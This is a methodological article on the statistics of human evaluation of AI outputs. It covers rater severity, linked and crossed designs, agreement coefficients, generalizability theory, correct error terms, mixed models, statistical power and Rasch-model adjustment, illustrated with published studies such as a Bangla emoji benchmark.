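Assuming the earlier values, with m = 5 and therefore σ²_e = 0.25, and a σ²_si of 0.2, the standard error depends on how many prompts the ten raters cover. If they all score the same five prompts, K is 5 and the standard error is 0.33, almost as large as in the design where each rater saw only one system. If each rater scores five prompts that no one else scores, K is 50 and the standard error falls to 0.19 for the same amount of work. The gain disappears only if the evaluator cares about just the original five prompts, because then any advantage they give one system isn't an error.

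Steen and Markert tested this choice by simulation. They first collected real ratings of five summaries for each of 100 news articles, four written by systems and one by a human. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five, and three people rated every summary in each block, which made 60 raters and 1,500 ratings for each quality judged. They used these ratings to estimate how much scores varied between raters and between articles, both in general level and in which systems scored higher. They then generated artificial evaluations with equal numbers of ratings, in which either several raters shared each article or every rater had separate articles. Using separate articles gave a better chance of detecting a difference between systems at every study size, and the advantage was greatest when there were few ratings.

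Steen and Markert call the better design "nested", which could mislead someone planning an evaluation, because each rater still compared all the systems on every article they read. The advantage came from covering more articles, and the study is not evidence for showing each rater only one system. Similarly, Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, rating each translation once across all available documents gave more stable rankings than rating each one twice across half as many documents.

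Giving each rater separate items requires more material. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 participants who each respond 15 times, which takes 15 stimuli if everyone shares them and 450 if no one does. They suggest a compromise of three groups of ten people, each with its own 15 stimuli, for 45 in total. Without shared outputs, the evaluator also can't measure agreement between raters or learn how people disagree about a particular reply. Studies of disagreement, such as DICES, therefore need many ratings of the same output.

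### Partial overlap and linkage

Raters' severity also cannot be compared if they rate no outputs in common. In an example from Knowles, annotators X and Y score separate sets of sentences, and X gives higher scores on average. X may be more lenient, or X's sentences may have been better translated, in which case X could even be the harsher of the two. Systems A and B can still be compared if X and Y each rate both. The unknown difference in severity becomes a problem when there are too many systems for one person to rate, or when the evaluator wants to compare scores from different raters directly.

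Linkage is enough overlap to place all raters and outputs on one scale. The overlap can be indirect. If raters 1 and 2 share some outputs, and raters 2 and 3 share others, then rater 2 connects raters 1 and 3. Linkage lets a statistical model estimate r and subtract it, but does not cancel r by itself. It also leaves (s × r) in place and uses ratings that could have gone to new items. Comparisons across long chains are less precise. If ten raters form a chain in which each shares outputs only with the next, the estimated gap in severity between the first and the last depends on nine links, and its error variance is nine times that of a single link.

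Several ratings per output don't guarantee linkage, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out, because a group of raters may score the same outputs as one another and nothing that anyone outside the group scores. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, part of the manual for Facets, a program that fits many-facet Rasch models, gives an example with four judges and seven examinees. These are the scores on the first of five items:

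| Judge | Anne | Betty | Chris | David | Edward | Fred | George |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avogadro | 5 | 9 | 3 | | | | |
| Brahe | 6 | 8 | 4 | | | | |
| Cavendish | | | | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Davey | | | | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

In an example in Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, each examinee has two judges. Avogadro and Brahe judge only Anne, Betty and Chris, who have no other judges. Betty has the highest scores, but no one can tell whether this is because she is the best or because her judges are lenient. If all three examinees were one point better than assumed and both judges one point harsher, the expected scores would be the same. The program therefore reports one of infinitely many equally good solutions.

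The separate blocks in the table are the clearest sign of an unlinked design. In a larger dataset, they are visible only after the analyst sorts the rows and columns, but Facets searches for them and warns of "disjoint subsets". Standard errors and measures of fit don't reveal the problem, because missing links don't affect them. A related problem can arise even when raters and outputs do overlap. If every rater scores half of the outputs in the upper half of the scale and the rest in the lower half, the data don't show how far apart the two groups of outputs are.

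Winsteps recommends filling the planned design with made-up scores and running the analysis before anyone starts rating. Analyzing real scores as they come in also helps, because the evaluator can still move a few raters from one block to the other. Once rating is over, the evaluator can compare examinees across blocks only by making an assumption. Over all five items, Betty averages 6.3 and George, the best in the other block, averages 5.3. If the two pairs of judges are equally severe on average, Betty leads by 1.0. If the two groups of examinees are equally good on average, the 0.44 gap between the blocks' mean scores is due to the judges, and Betty leads by only 0.56. Random assignment of judges would justify the first assumption, and random assignment of examinees would justify the second. Comparing raw averages also requires an assumption, since *Judging Plans and Facets* notes that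 raw scores treat all judges as equally severe.

### Hiding the system's identity

Knowing which system wrote an answer can change its score, just as different descriptions of the same model changed people's ratings in Morabito and colleagues' experiment. If raters have different opinions of a company, those opinions add to (s × r), and a larger panel will average them out. But if nearly everyone expects the famous model to be better, that expectation adds to s, and adding raters makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Hiding the system's name removes both effects, though it can fail if raters recognize the system's style. It doesn't remove raters' preferences for that style.

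Position on the screen can also reveal a system's identity. In *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (2023), annotators saw three or four models' outputs on one page, in random order so that they couldn't learn which model came first. Raters may need shielding from other information too. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored 209 recordings without knowing which ones the researchers had deliberately altered or seeing the scores of the AI judges under study. The people who run an evaluation can also bias it, for instance by stopping when their own system is ahead. *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for evaluating translations, therefore hides the running results behind a button.

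Blinding raters to the system's name takes little effort, but it slightly changes what the ratings measure. Customers will see the product's name, so a company that wants to predict their satisfaction may want ratings both with the name shown and with it hidden.

### Balancing the order

In a crossed design, the order in which raters see the systems can also affect scores, and the additive model doesn't include this effect. If raters tire and score the second answer 0.3 lower than the first, a system that always comes second loses 0.3. If half the raters see A first and half see B first, each system loses 0.15 on average and the difference between them is correct. Randomizing the order for each trial has the same effect in the long run. In *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), 106 listeners each made 30 comparisons among 24 systems, with the order randomized in each comparison.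 Varying the order takes a little programming and adds some noise if the analysis ignores order.

Balancing removes only order effects that are the same for both systems. Suppose a strong answer from A lowers B's score by one point when B comes second, while a weak answer from B raises A's score by 0.4 points when A comes second. With balanced orders, B loses 0.5 points on average and A gains 0.2, so the difference between them is 0.7 points too large. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the scores from raters who saw A first with those from raters who saw B first.

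### When the first system changes the rater

Sometimes exposure to one system changes the rater so much that their rating of the next measures something else. For example, the first chatbot may have already changed a participant's mind before they talk to the second. A person who has learned to recognize one system's text as machine-written may use the same clues on another, and a red-teamer who has found a working attack will try it again. Judd and colleagues add that participants who see both conditions may guess the purpose of the study.

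Balancing the order can't repair this, because the second rating no longer measures the second system's effect on someone who hasn't seen the first. If the order was random, the evaluator can still use each rater's first ratings as a randomized design with one system per rater. But with ten raters, only five start with each system, and with the variances used above the standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.51.

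A planned study would assign each rater to one system at random and recruit more raters, because the rater effect r stays in the comparison. It can still use the same items for both systems, since a prompt doesn't change when another person reads it. Persuasion studies add a control arm to measure how much opinions change without the system.

### Anchor outputs and vignettes

An evaluator who can't have every rater score every system can still have raters score some of the same outputs. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* describes a set of responses that most or all raters score, which links raters directly instead of through a chain of overlapping assignments. In an AI evaluation, the set would be fixed outputs, ideally of varied quality, mixed in with the outputs under test.

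Suppose each rater scores m outputs from a third system, C, as well as m outputs from either A or B. The evaluator subtracts the rater's average for C from the average for A or B. Severity cancels, but the rater's taste for C and the errors in C's scores come in. The variance of the difference between A and B is then

4(σ²_sr + σ²_e/m)/n

With the same values as before, the standard error is 0.24, between the 0.36 of the design without anchors and the 0.17 of the crossed design. Raters do twice as much work. The subtraction adds more noise than it removes if σ²_r is smaller than σ²_sr + σ²_e/m. Anchors from several systems reduce this risk, since a rater's likes and dislikes for particular systems partly average out.

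Anchors can also reveal differences in scale use that are more complicated than severity. Survey researchers developed anchoring vignettes for this because people from different countries mean different things by "a lot" or "some". King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns. Respondents also answered the question for five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, whose neighbors were about to vote in a candidate who had promised to fix the problem, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

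In their raw answers, Mexican respondents reported less political say than Chinese respondents, although Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office. King and colleagues then replaced each person's answer with its position among that person's own vignette ratings, which reversed the order of the countries. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in the vignettes. The samples came from two Chinese and three Mexican provinces, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a description of the countries.

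The same recoding works for AI outputs. Three anchors give seven positions: 1 is below the worst anchor, 2 is level with it, 3 is between the worst and the middle one, and so on up to 7, above the best. Suppose one rater scores the anchors 2, 3 and 5 and a new answer 4, while another scores the anchors 3, 5 and 7 and the same answer 5. The second rater's score is higher, but it puts the answer at position 4, level with the middle anchor, while the first rater's score puts it at position 5, between the middle and best anchors. The recoding removes severity and centrality together, without assuming that a harsh rater subtracts the same amount everywhere. However, it discards information by recording only the order, and it requires every rater to score every anchor. To save money, King and colleagues developed a statistical model that needs vignette ratings from only some of the respondents.

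One of the method's two assumptions is response consistency, which means that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being measured. This is easier to believe when raters score AI outputs than when they rate themselves, because the anchors and the new outputs are the same kind of object. It would fail if raters recognized the anchors as a test and scored them with special care.

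Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives a vignette at the same level, apart from random error. This is the harder assumption to meet in AI evaluation, because two clinicians with different standards may disagree about how good an anchor reply is. The recoding would then treat their disagreement as a difference in how they use the scale and shift all their other scores to correct for it. A factual answer with one clear mistake is therefore a safer anchor than a joke or a piece of advice. A simple check is whether raters put the anchors in the same order, because differences in severity or centrality alone would not reverse it.

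## Measuring rater variance and testing system differences

After collecting ratings, an evaluator must measure how much the raters disagree and test whether the gap between two systems is larger than that disagreement could produce by chance. The choice of analysis can change the conclusion. Sadab and Sakhawat discovered this when they audited their own benchmark, in which eight language models expressed the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored the emojis for 290 Bangla sentences from 1 to 5 for how well they captured the emotion. Every rater scored every model on every sentence, for a total of 6,960 ratings. In a conventional analysis, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differ significantly, but none do when the three raters are treated as a sample from a larger population.

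### What agreement coefficients measure

The three raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, so one of them was far more lenient than the others. Sadab and Sakhawat first measured agreement with Pearson correlations, which were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17 for the three pairs of raters. A Pearson correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. It doesn't measure differences in severity, because adding a constant to one rater's scores, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves the correlation unchanged.

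Krippendorff's alpha is sensitive to severity. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between raters on the same output, and D_e is the average disagreement between two scores drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when two scores for the same output differ as much as two random scores. It is negative when they differ even more. The ordinal version takes account of how far apart two ratings are without assuming that the steps of the scale are equal.

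The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. The version called ICC(2,1) applies to a single rating and treats the raters as a random sample:

ICC(2,1) = σ²_o/(σ²_o + σ²_r + σ²_e)

Here σ²_o is the variance between outputs, σ²_r is the variance in rater severity, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. Averaging k raters divides σ²_r and σ²_e by k, and the result is ICC(2,k).

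Suppose one rater scores three outputs 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. The Pearson correlation is 1. The variance between outputs is 1 and the variance in rater severity is 2, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. The squared difference between the raters is 4 on every output, and two of the six scores drawn at random also have an average squared difference of 4, so alpha for interval data is 0.

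| Coefficient | Invented example | Emoji ratings | Difference in severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.17 to 0.18 | No effect |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.33 | 0.116 | Lowers the coefficient |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0 | 0.014 | Lowers the coefficient |

In the emoji study, the 95% interval for alpha runs from −0.011 to 0.039, so agreement between raters was hardly distinguishable from chance. One pair of raters had a correlation of 0.166 but an alpha of −0.109.

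Averaging over raters improves reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if single ratings have a reliability of ρ, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). The emoji study's single-rating reliability of 0.116 becomes 0.282 with three raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, uses the formula to choose its number of raters. Reaching its target reliability of 0.75 takes 3(1 − ρ)/ρ ratings per drawing, rounded up. After a pilot on 30 drawings, the cautious end of the estimates was 12 ratings for creativity and 8 for recognizability, so the researchers collected 12 for each.

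This calculation concerns the reliability of a drawing's score, which differs from the reliability of a comparison between models. Steen and Markert found an alpha of only 0.22 for ratings of how coherent summaries were. But when they repeatedly split their data into halves with no raters or documents in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. Individual ratings were noisy, but averaging over 60 raters and 100 articles removed much of the noise. Raters can also agree well about outputs even when they can't tell the systems apart, if some prompts are easy for every system and others are hard.

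High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right, either. If ten raters all reward confident prose, they may all give a confident but false answer a 6. No coefficient computed from their scores can reveal a bias they all share, and neither can the variance analysis below.

A scoring guide can also introduce a shared bias. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists in 58 simulated consultations. Four other audiologists scored the transcripts without knowing which were the AI's, and rated the AI 1.35 points higher on a 5-point scale. But the developers had built the system's rules by scoring practice consultations on the same 21-item rubric that the raters later used. Some rules, such as checking that the patient has understood, closely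 match rubric items. Anyone who applies the rubric faithfully will favor a system built to satisfy it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blinding the raters doesn't solve this problem.

### From mean squares to the generalizability coefficient

To find out whether raters agree about systems, an evaluator has to separate the rater-by-system interaction from the other sources of variance. In generalizability theory, a first study estimates these variance components, and a decision study then uses them to predict how reliable an evaluation with more raters or items would be.

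The components are the variances of the seven terms that the additive model adds to μ. The last term, e, is also called the residual. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of essay scoring, treats tasks and raters as random factors because its conclusions should hold for other tasks and raters.

The estimates come from mean squares, which measure how widely a set of averages spreads. The mean square for systems is the variance of the systems' average scores multiplied by the number of ratings behind each average. With n raters and K items, the averages of the systems have an expected variance of

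σ²_s + σ²_sr/n + σ²_si/K + σ²_e/(nK)

Rater severity and item difficulty are missing because, in a crossed design, they are the same for every system. Multiplying by nK gives the expected mean square, the value that the mean square would have on average over many repetitions of the study. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

| Source | Expected mean square | Observed in the emoji study |
|---|---|---|
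| Systems | nKσ²_s + Kσ²_sr + nσ²_si + σ²_e | 11.85 |
| System × rater | Kσ²_sr + σ²_e | 20.25 |
| Residual | σ²_e | 0.64 |

An analyst solves for the variance components starting with the residual, σ²_e. In the emoji study σ²_e is 0.64, and σ²_sr is (20.25 − 0.64)/290, or 0.068. One rater's taste typically shifts a model's average by 0.26 points, the square root of 0.068. The eight models' averages span only 0.34 points, from 3.325 to 3.667.

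The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from real differences between systems:

G = σ²_s/(σ²_s + σ²_sr/n + σ²_si/K + σ²_e/(nK))

Adding items reduces the last two terms but not σ²_sr/n. Sadab and Sakhawat report a G of 0.336 for their three raters, below the conventional target of 0.8. Based on their figures, even an unlimited number of sentences would raise G only to about 0.35.

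G applies to comparisons between systems. If the actual scores matter, as when a product has to average at least 4, rater severity and item difficulty also count as error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the formulas for G and for the coefficient in this second case, Φ. In the emoji study, the variance of rater severity is about 0.57, and the inputs that give a G of 0.336 give a Φ of about 0.05. A different panel could easily have scored every model half a point higher or lower.

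### The choice of error term

An F test divides the mean square for systems by another mean square, called the error term. If the systems are equally good, the two mean squares should contain the same variance components, so their ratio should be close to 1.

The emoji study gives F = 18.62 and a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ when the residual is used as the error term. But the mean square for systems also includes Kσ²_sr, the effect of raters' tastes, which the residual does not. If the models were equal in quality, tastes alone would produce a ratio of about 32 (20.25/0.64), well above the observed one.

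When the system-by-rater interaction is the error term, the raters' differing tastes contribute to both mean squares in the F ratio. The three raters disagreed about the models more than the models differed, so F is 11.85/20.25, or 0.59, with a p-value of 0.76.

Evaluators rarely compute these ratios by hand. More often, they average the panel's scores for each output and run a paired test over the items. This has the same flaw, because it treats the panel's average taste as a property of the systems. The paired test produced the 19 significant pairs, 13 of which survived Holm's correction for multiple tests. Sadab and Sakhawat found no significant pairs when they instead tested three differences for each pair of models, one per rater. All three raters agreed on the better model in only 5 of the 28 pairs, fewer than the 7 expected by chance.

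The published figures are enough to estimate how many false positives to expect. For a paired test over these sentences, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.045, so any gap above 0.089 is significant. If the models were equally good and raters' tastes varied as much as they did in this study, the gaps would have a standard deviation of about 0.216, and 68% of them, or 19 of 28 pairs, would exceed 0.089. The conventional test also found 19 significant pairs.

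Sadab and Sakhawat also report that raters account for 22.1% of the total sum of squares, a measure of all the variation in the scores, while systems account for 0.7%. The raters' share is severity, which doesn't affect the ranking in a crossed design, so the relevant comparison is between the mean squares for systems and for the interaction.

Removing one rater at a time makes the instability visible:

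| Panel | Top model | Rank of Claude 3 Haiku | Correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters | Gemma 3 27B | 3 | |
| Without rater 1 | Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 0.55 |
| Without rater 2 | Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 0.90 |
| Without rater 3 | Mistral Large | 8 | 0.62 |

According to the paper's abstract, the winner changes whenever any one rater is removed, but it changes in only two of the three cases. The correlations also make the benchmark look more reliable than it is, because two of the three raters contribute to both rankings. Kendall correlations, which compare the order of each pair of models, were −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00 between individual raters' rankings.

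### The fixed-effect fallacy

An analyst who uses the wrong error term treats the raters as a fixed factor, as if they were the only raters of interest, and then draws conclusions about raters in general. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this kind of mistake famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", though Coleman had raised it in 1964, as the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* notes. Psychologists were testing people on a few dozen words and treating the people as a sample but the words as the whole language. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) showed that the same error biases studies in which people respond to pictures of faces. AI evaluators often do the reverse, treating the prompts as a sample but not the raters.

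The error can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in which the flawed tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have in extreme cases. Steen and Markert ran a similar simulation for text summarization. They used a model of their real ratings to generate scores for equally good systems, with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three raters scored every summary, standard tests found a significant difference in about 40% of trials instead of 5%. With 60 raters, the rate was still about 3 percentage points too high.

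Clark's remedy needs only the two F values that researchers already had, F₁ from an analysis by participants and F₂ from an analysis by items:

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

The emoji study's F is 0.59 with raters as the unit and about 13 with sentences. The smaller F largely determines min F′, which is 0.56. Forster and Dickinson found that min F′ closely approximates the full test, but that both are very conservative when people differ little in how they respond to the treatment or when items differ little from one another. An evaluator who relies on min F′ may therefore miss real differences between systems when raters have nearly the same tastes.

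Treating raters as fixed is correct when they are the only people whose judgment counts, as when a law firm's three partners choose a drafting tool for themselves.

### Mixed models with rater slopes

Mean squares work best when every rater has scored everything. For incomplete data, analysts use mixed models, which combine fixed effects, such as the average difference between two systems, with random effects that vary from rater to rater or item to item. For two systems coded X = −½ and X = +½, the model is

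y = (β₀ + r₀ + i₀) + (β₁ + r₁ + i₁)X + e

The coefficient β₁ is the difference between the systems, averaged over all raters and items. The random intercept r₀ is a rater's severity, and the random slope r₁ is the rater-by-system interaction. The terms i₀ and i₁ are the corresponding random intercept and slope for items.

Judd and colleagues give code for fitting such models in R, SAS and SPSS. In R's lme4 package, the formula for this case is `y ~ X + (X | rater) + (X | item)`, and the data file needs one row per rating. With complete data, the model's test of β₁ uses the same comparison as the F test against the interaction. Steen and Markert use a version for ordinal scales. It models the probability that a score is at or below each point on the scale, so it doesn't assume that the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 4 to 5.

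Writing `(1 | rater)`, which leaves out the slope, is an easy mistake. An intercept was enough to correct the comparisons between demographic groups in the offensiveness data because each rater belongs to only one group. But when every rater scores both systems, rater severity cancels out of the difference between them, and a model with only an intercept in effect tests that difference against the residual.

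Rater slopes don't always matter. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) modeled how people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding rater intercepts improved the model but adding slopes didn't, which suggests that those raters differed in how they used the response scale, not in how they interpreted the sentences. However, the study didn't compare systems, and an evaluator can't know beforehand whether slopes will matter for a new task. Fitting them does little harm if they turn out to be negligible.

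Three raters give a mixed model very little information about how the difference between systems varies from rater to rater (the random slopes). The software may estimate that variance as zero, and the test then uses only the residual variance, without any obvious warning. A t-test on one difference per rater is cruder but doesn't have this weakness.

Another option is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws new datasets at random from the existing one, with repeats, and observes how much the result varies. The outcome depends on whether the draw keeps each rater's scores together. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* tested this with simulated models whose answers came from real safety ratings, one of them with 30% of its answers randomly altered. In the smaller DICES set, with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019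 when the researchers drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they drew whole raters. A second dataset had comments in batches of 20, with each batch rated by its own group of raters. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference from 500 to 2,500. The bootstrap needs a reasonably large panel, since only ten different panels can be drawn from three raters.

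### What the emoji raters were responding to

Sadab and Sakhawat suspected that the ranking reflected output length. The average number of emojis in a model's output accounted for 78.7% of the variance between the models' average scores. Across all ratings, each additional emoji was associated with a score 0.159 points higher (standard error 0.015). The best and worst models differed by 0.341 points, slightly more than the difference associated with two additional emojis.

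The raters also differed greatly here. The slopes were 0.085, −0.024 (not significantly different from zero) and 0.329 points per emoji. One rater's ranking of the models correlated with length at 0.95, and another's at −0.26.

The same objection applies to this finding as to the leaderboard. The standard error of 0.015 is far too small if raters are a sample and their slopes vary this much. Treating the three slopes as three observations gives an average of 0.13 with a standard error of 0.10, which isn't significant. The data show that one rater strongly favored longer outputs and another mildly favored them, but they don't show that Bangla speakers in general do.

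To remove the influence of length, Sadab and Sakhawat also compared models only on sentences where both had produced the same number of emojis, which left 2,599 comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth to first, winning 60.3% of its comparisons, and Grok 4 Fast rose from last to fourth. The correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.12, which is closer to a reshuffle than to the reversal described in the paper's abstract, and Gemma 3 27B, the original winner, fell only to second. The intervals around the new win rates treat the comparisons as independent, although they come from the same three people, so the new order may be no more stable than the old one.

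### Would 27 raters be enough?

From their variance components, Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that 27 raters would bring G to 0.8 on the same sentences, and 70 would bring it to 0.9. Both numbers depend on σ²_s, the variance of the models' true quality. The expected mean squares give a standard estimate of it. Subtracting the interaction's mean square from the systems' and dividing by the 870 ratings per model gives

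(11.85 − 20.25)/870 ≈ −0.01

The small system-by-item term hardly changes this. A true variance can't be negative, so the negative estimate means that the models' averages lie closer together than tastes and noise alone would normally put them. If the models were equally good, their averages would be expected to have a variance of 0.0233, but the observed variance is 0.0136. Analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero, and *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* does the same. With the estimate set to zero, G would be zero for any number of raters.

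Sadab and Sakhawat don't explain how they estimated σ²_s in the text or in the appendix on their analysis settings. Their three published results, the G of 0.336 and the panels of 27 and 70 raters, all follow if σ²_s is 0.0119, which is the plain variance of the eight average scores, with a divisor of eight and no noise subtracted. If they used this value, the numerator of G includes the noise that G is supposed to separate from quality, and 27 raters is too low as a best estimate.

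Even so, the true variance may not be zero. Treating the models as a sample too, a 95% interval for σ²_s runs from 0 to about 0.039:

| Assumed variance between models | G with three raters | Raters needed for G = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard estimate) | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.0119 (plain variance of the averages) | 0.34 | 27 |
| 0.039 (upper end of the interval) | 0.63 | 8 |

Sadab and Sakhawat recommend a small crossed pilot to find out how many raters an evaluation needs, but they acknowledge that estimates from three raters, as in their study, are imprecise. A pilot for this purpose needs more raters than theirs had, even if each rater scores far fewer sentences.

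### What a null result leaves open

The correct test has little power (the probability of detecting a real difference) with three raters. In the emoji study, the correct standard error of a difference between two models is √(2 × 20.25/870), or 0.216, and a gap has to exceed 0.46 to be significant. The largest observed gap was 0.34. If that were the true gap, a study of this size would detect it only about 31% of the time.

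The p-value of 0.76 is therefore no evidence that the models are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference between the top and bottom models runs from −0.12 to 0.80, and 0.80 would be a big difference on a 5-point scale. The ratings don't show which model is best or whether the models are tied. Going back to the conventional test wouldn't help, because it finds differences between two-thirds of equally good pairs and so isn't more powerful in any useful sense.

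Only more raters can help. For 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold, a crossed evaluation on a given set of items needs roughly

n = 15.7 × (σ²_sr + σ²_e/K)/d²

raters, where d is the smallest gap worth detecting. The emoji study's variances give these numbers:

| True gap on the 5-point scale | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 28 |
| 0.10 | 110 |

The number of raters needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between systems, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many raters. Because the estimate of σ²_sr comes from only three people, the true number needed could be half the calculated number or two and a half times it.

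Small panels have been normal for years. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues examined human evaluations from a 2019 conference on language processing. The most common design had three ratings per item, and 69% of the comparisons used 100 items or fewer. Only 24% of the experiments reported any significance test. The researchers also estimated typical rater and item variances from several large datasets and used them to simulate new evaluations. In the higher-variance simulations, evaluations with three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale.

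In Card and colleagues' simulation settings, raters' preferences between two systems had a standard deviation of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 86% of the error variance in the typical design came from having only three raters. The simulation probably understates the problem, because it counted a result as significant when its t-statistic exceeded 1.96, a threshold for large samples. When most of the uncertainty comes from three people, the appropriate threshold is closer to 4.3.

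Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Card and colleagues explain that when a small study finds a significant difference, chance has usually exaggerated it and has sometimes reversed its direction. Judd and colleagues show that if the sample for one random factor stays small, power levels off below 100% however large the other sample becomes, so adding items can't make up for having too few raters.

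Larger panels have become more common, at least where many systems are compared. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* simulated its 24-system design before recruiting and set a minimum of 80 listeners, which gave a 92% chance of recovering the ranking. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, checked afterwards how many raters it had needed. The ranking reached a correlation of at least 0.95 with the final one after about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven. Because the comparison was with the study's own full ranking, it measures stability and can't reveal a preference that all the raters shared.

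A small panel can be enough when the difference is large. The four audiologists in the study by Li and colleagues had only moderate agreement, with an ICC(2,1) of 0.57, but each scored the AI higher than the human audiologists, by between 0.64 and 2.34 points. The average advantage stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 when any one rater was left out. The reported p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰ exaggerates the certainty, because it comes from a test over the 58 cases and treats the raters as fixed. If raters were equally likely to favor the AI or the human audiologists, all four would favor the same side one time in eight.

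The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The advantage was 1.75 points in the Chinese cases and 0.91 in the English ones, but the rater with the largest difference, 2.34 points, scored only Chinese cases. Without that rater, the advantage in the Chinese cases falls to about 1.3 points. Li and colleagues can't tell whether this person was unusually hard on the human audiologists or, as a native speaker, noticed faults that the others missed.

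## Adjusting scores for rater severity and scale use

A crossed design cancels rater severity, but many evaluations can't use one because reviewers come and go over months or there are too many outputs for anyone to score them all. The evaluator then has to estimate each rater's severity and adjust the scores for it.

The simplest adjustment subtracts the reviewers' deviations from a batch's average score. Zhang and Esposito treat that average as the agent's true level plus each reviewer's usual deviation, weighted by that reviewer's share of the recordings. If a reviewer who scores 0.79 standard deviations below a colleague takes over half of each batch from that colleague, the average falls by about 0.4 even if the agent stays the same. This drop offset most of the 0.53 rise in the adjusted score between March and August.

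Adjusting scores by subtraction assumes that a harsh rater lowers every output's score by the same amount, which can't be right near the ends of a scale. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for scoring essays and speaking tests, instead subtracts severity from the log-odds of a score.

### A yes/no rating

Suppose raters mark each output as a pass or a fail. If P is the probability of a pass, the odds are P/(1 − P), and their natural logarithm is the log-odds, measured in logits. The model for this case is

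ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − ρ

where θ is the quality of the output and ρ is the severity of the rater. A harsh rater has a positive ρ. An output of quality 1 has log-odds of 0.5 with a rater of severity 0.5, which is a 0.62 probability of passing. With a rater of severity −0.5 the log-odds are 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. An excellent output of quality 4 passes with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99. The raters are one logit apart in both cases, but the gap in their pass rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, because neither of them can pass an output more often than always.

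The model also makes it possible to compare raters without knowing how good the outputs are. Take the outputs that only one of two raters passed. The odds that it was rater 2 are

P₂(1 − P₁)/(P₁(1 − P₂)) = exp(θ − ρ₂)/exp(θ − ρ₁) = exp(ρ₁ − ρ₂)

Output quality cancels out of the comparison between the two raters. If rater 2 alone passed 27 outputs and rater 1 alone passed 10, rater 1 is more severe by ln(27/10), or about 0.99 logits. Outputs on which the two agree do not affect this estimate. The same algebra gives a comparison of two outputs that does not depend on which rater scored them. This property, which measurement theorists call invariance, is the model's main attraction.

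### Ordered scales

For a scale with several points, the model applies the same idea to each step from one score to the next:

ln(P_k/P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability of score k. The difficulty δ belongs to the prompt or to the criterion, since high marks for factual accuracy may be harder to get than high marks for coherence. The threshold τ_k is the extra difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. Suppose a three-point scale has thresholds of −1 and 1, the difficulty is zero, and the output again has a quality of 1:

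| Rater's severity | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 55% | 33% | 2.21 |
| 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2.40 |
| −0.5 | 3% | 37% | 60% | 2.57 |

The middle row shows how to report results on the original scale. Few readers know what a quality of 1 logit means, but 2.40 is the average score that a rater of average severity would give. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of second-language writing, computed such a "fair average" for each learner. Some of its marks were half points and the model needs whole-number categories, so the study doubled the marks before fitting and halved the results afterwards.

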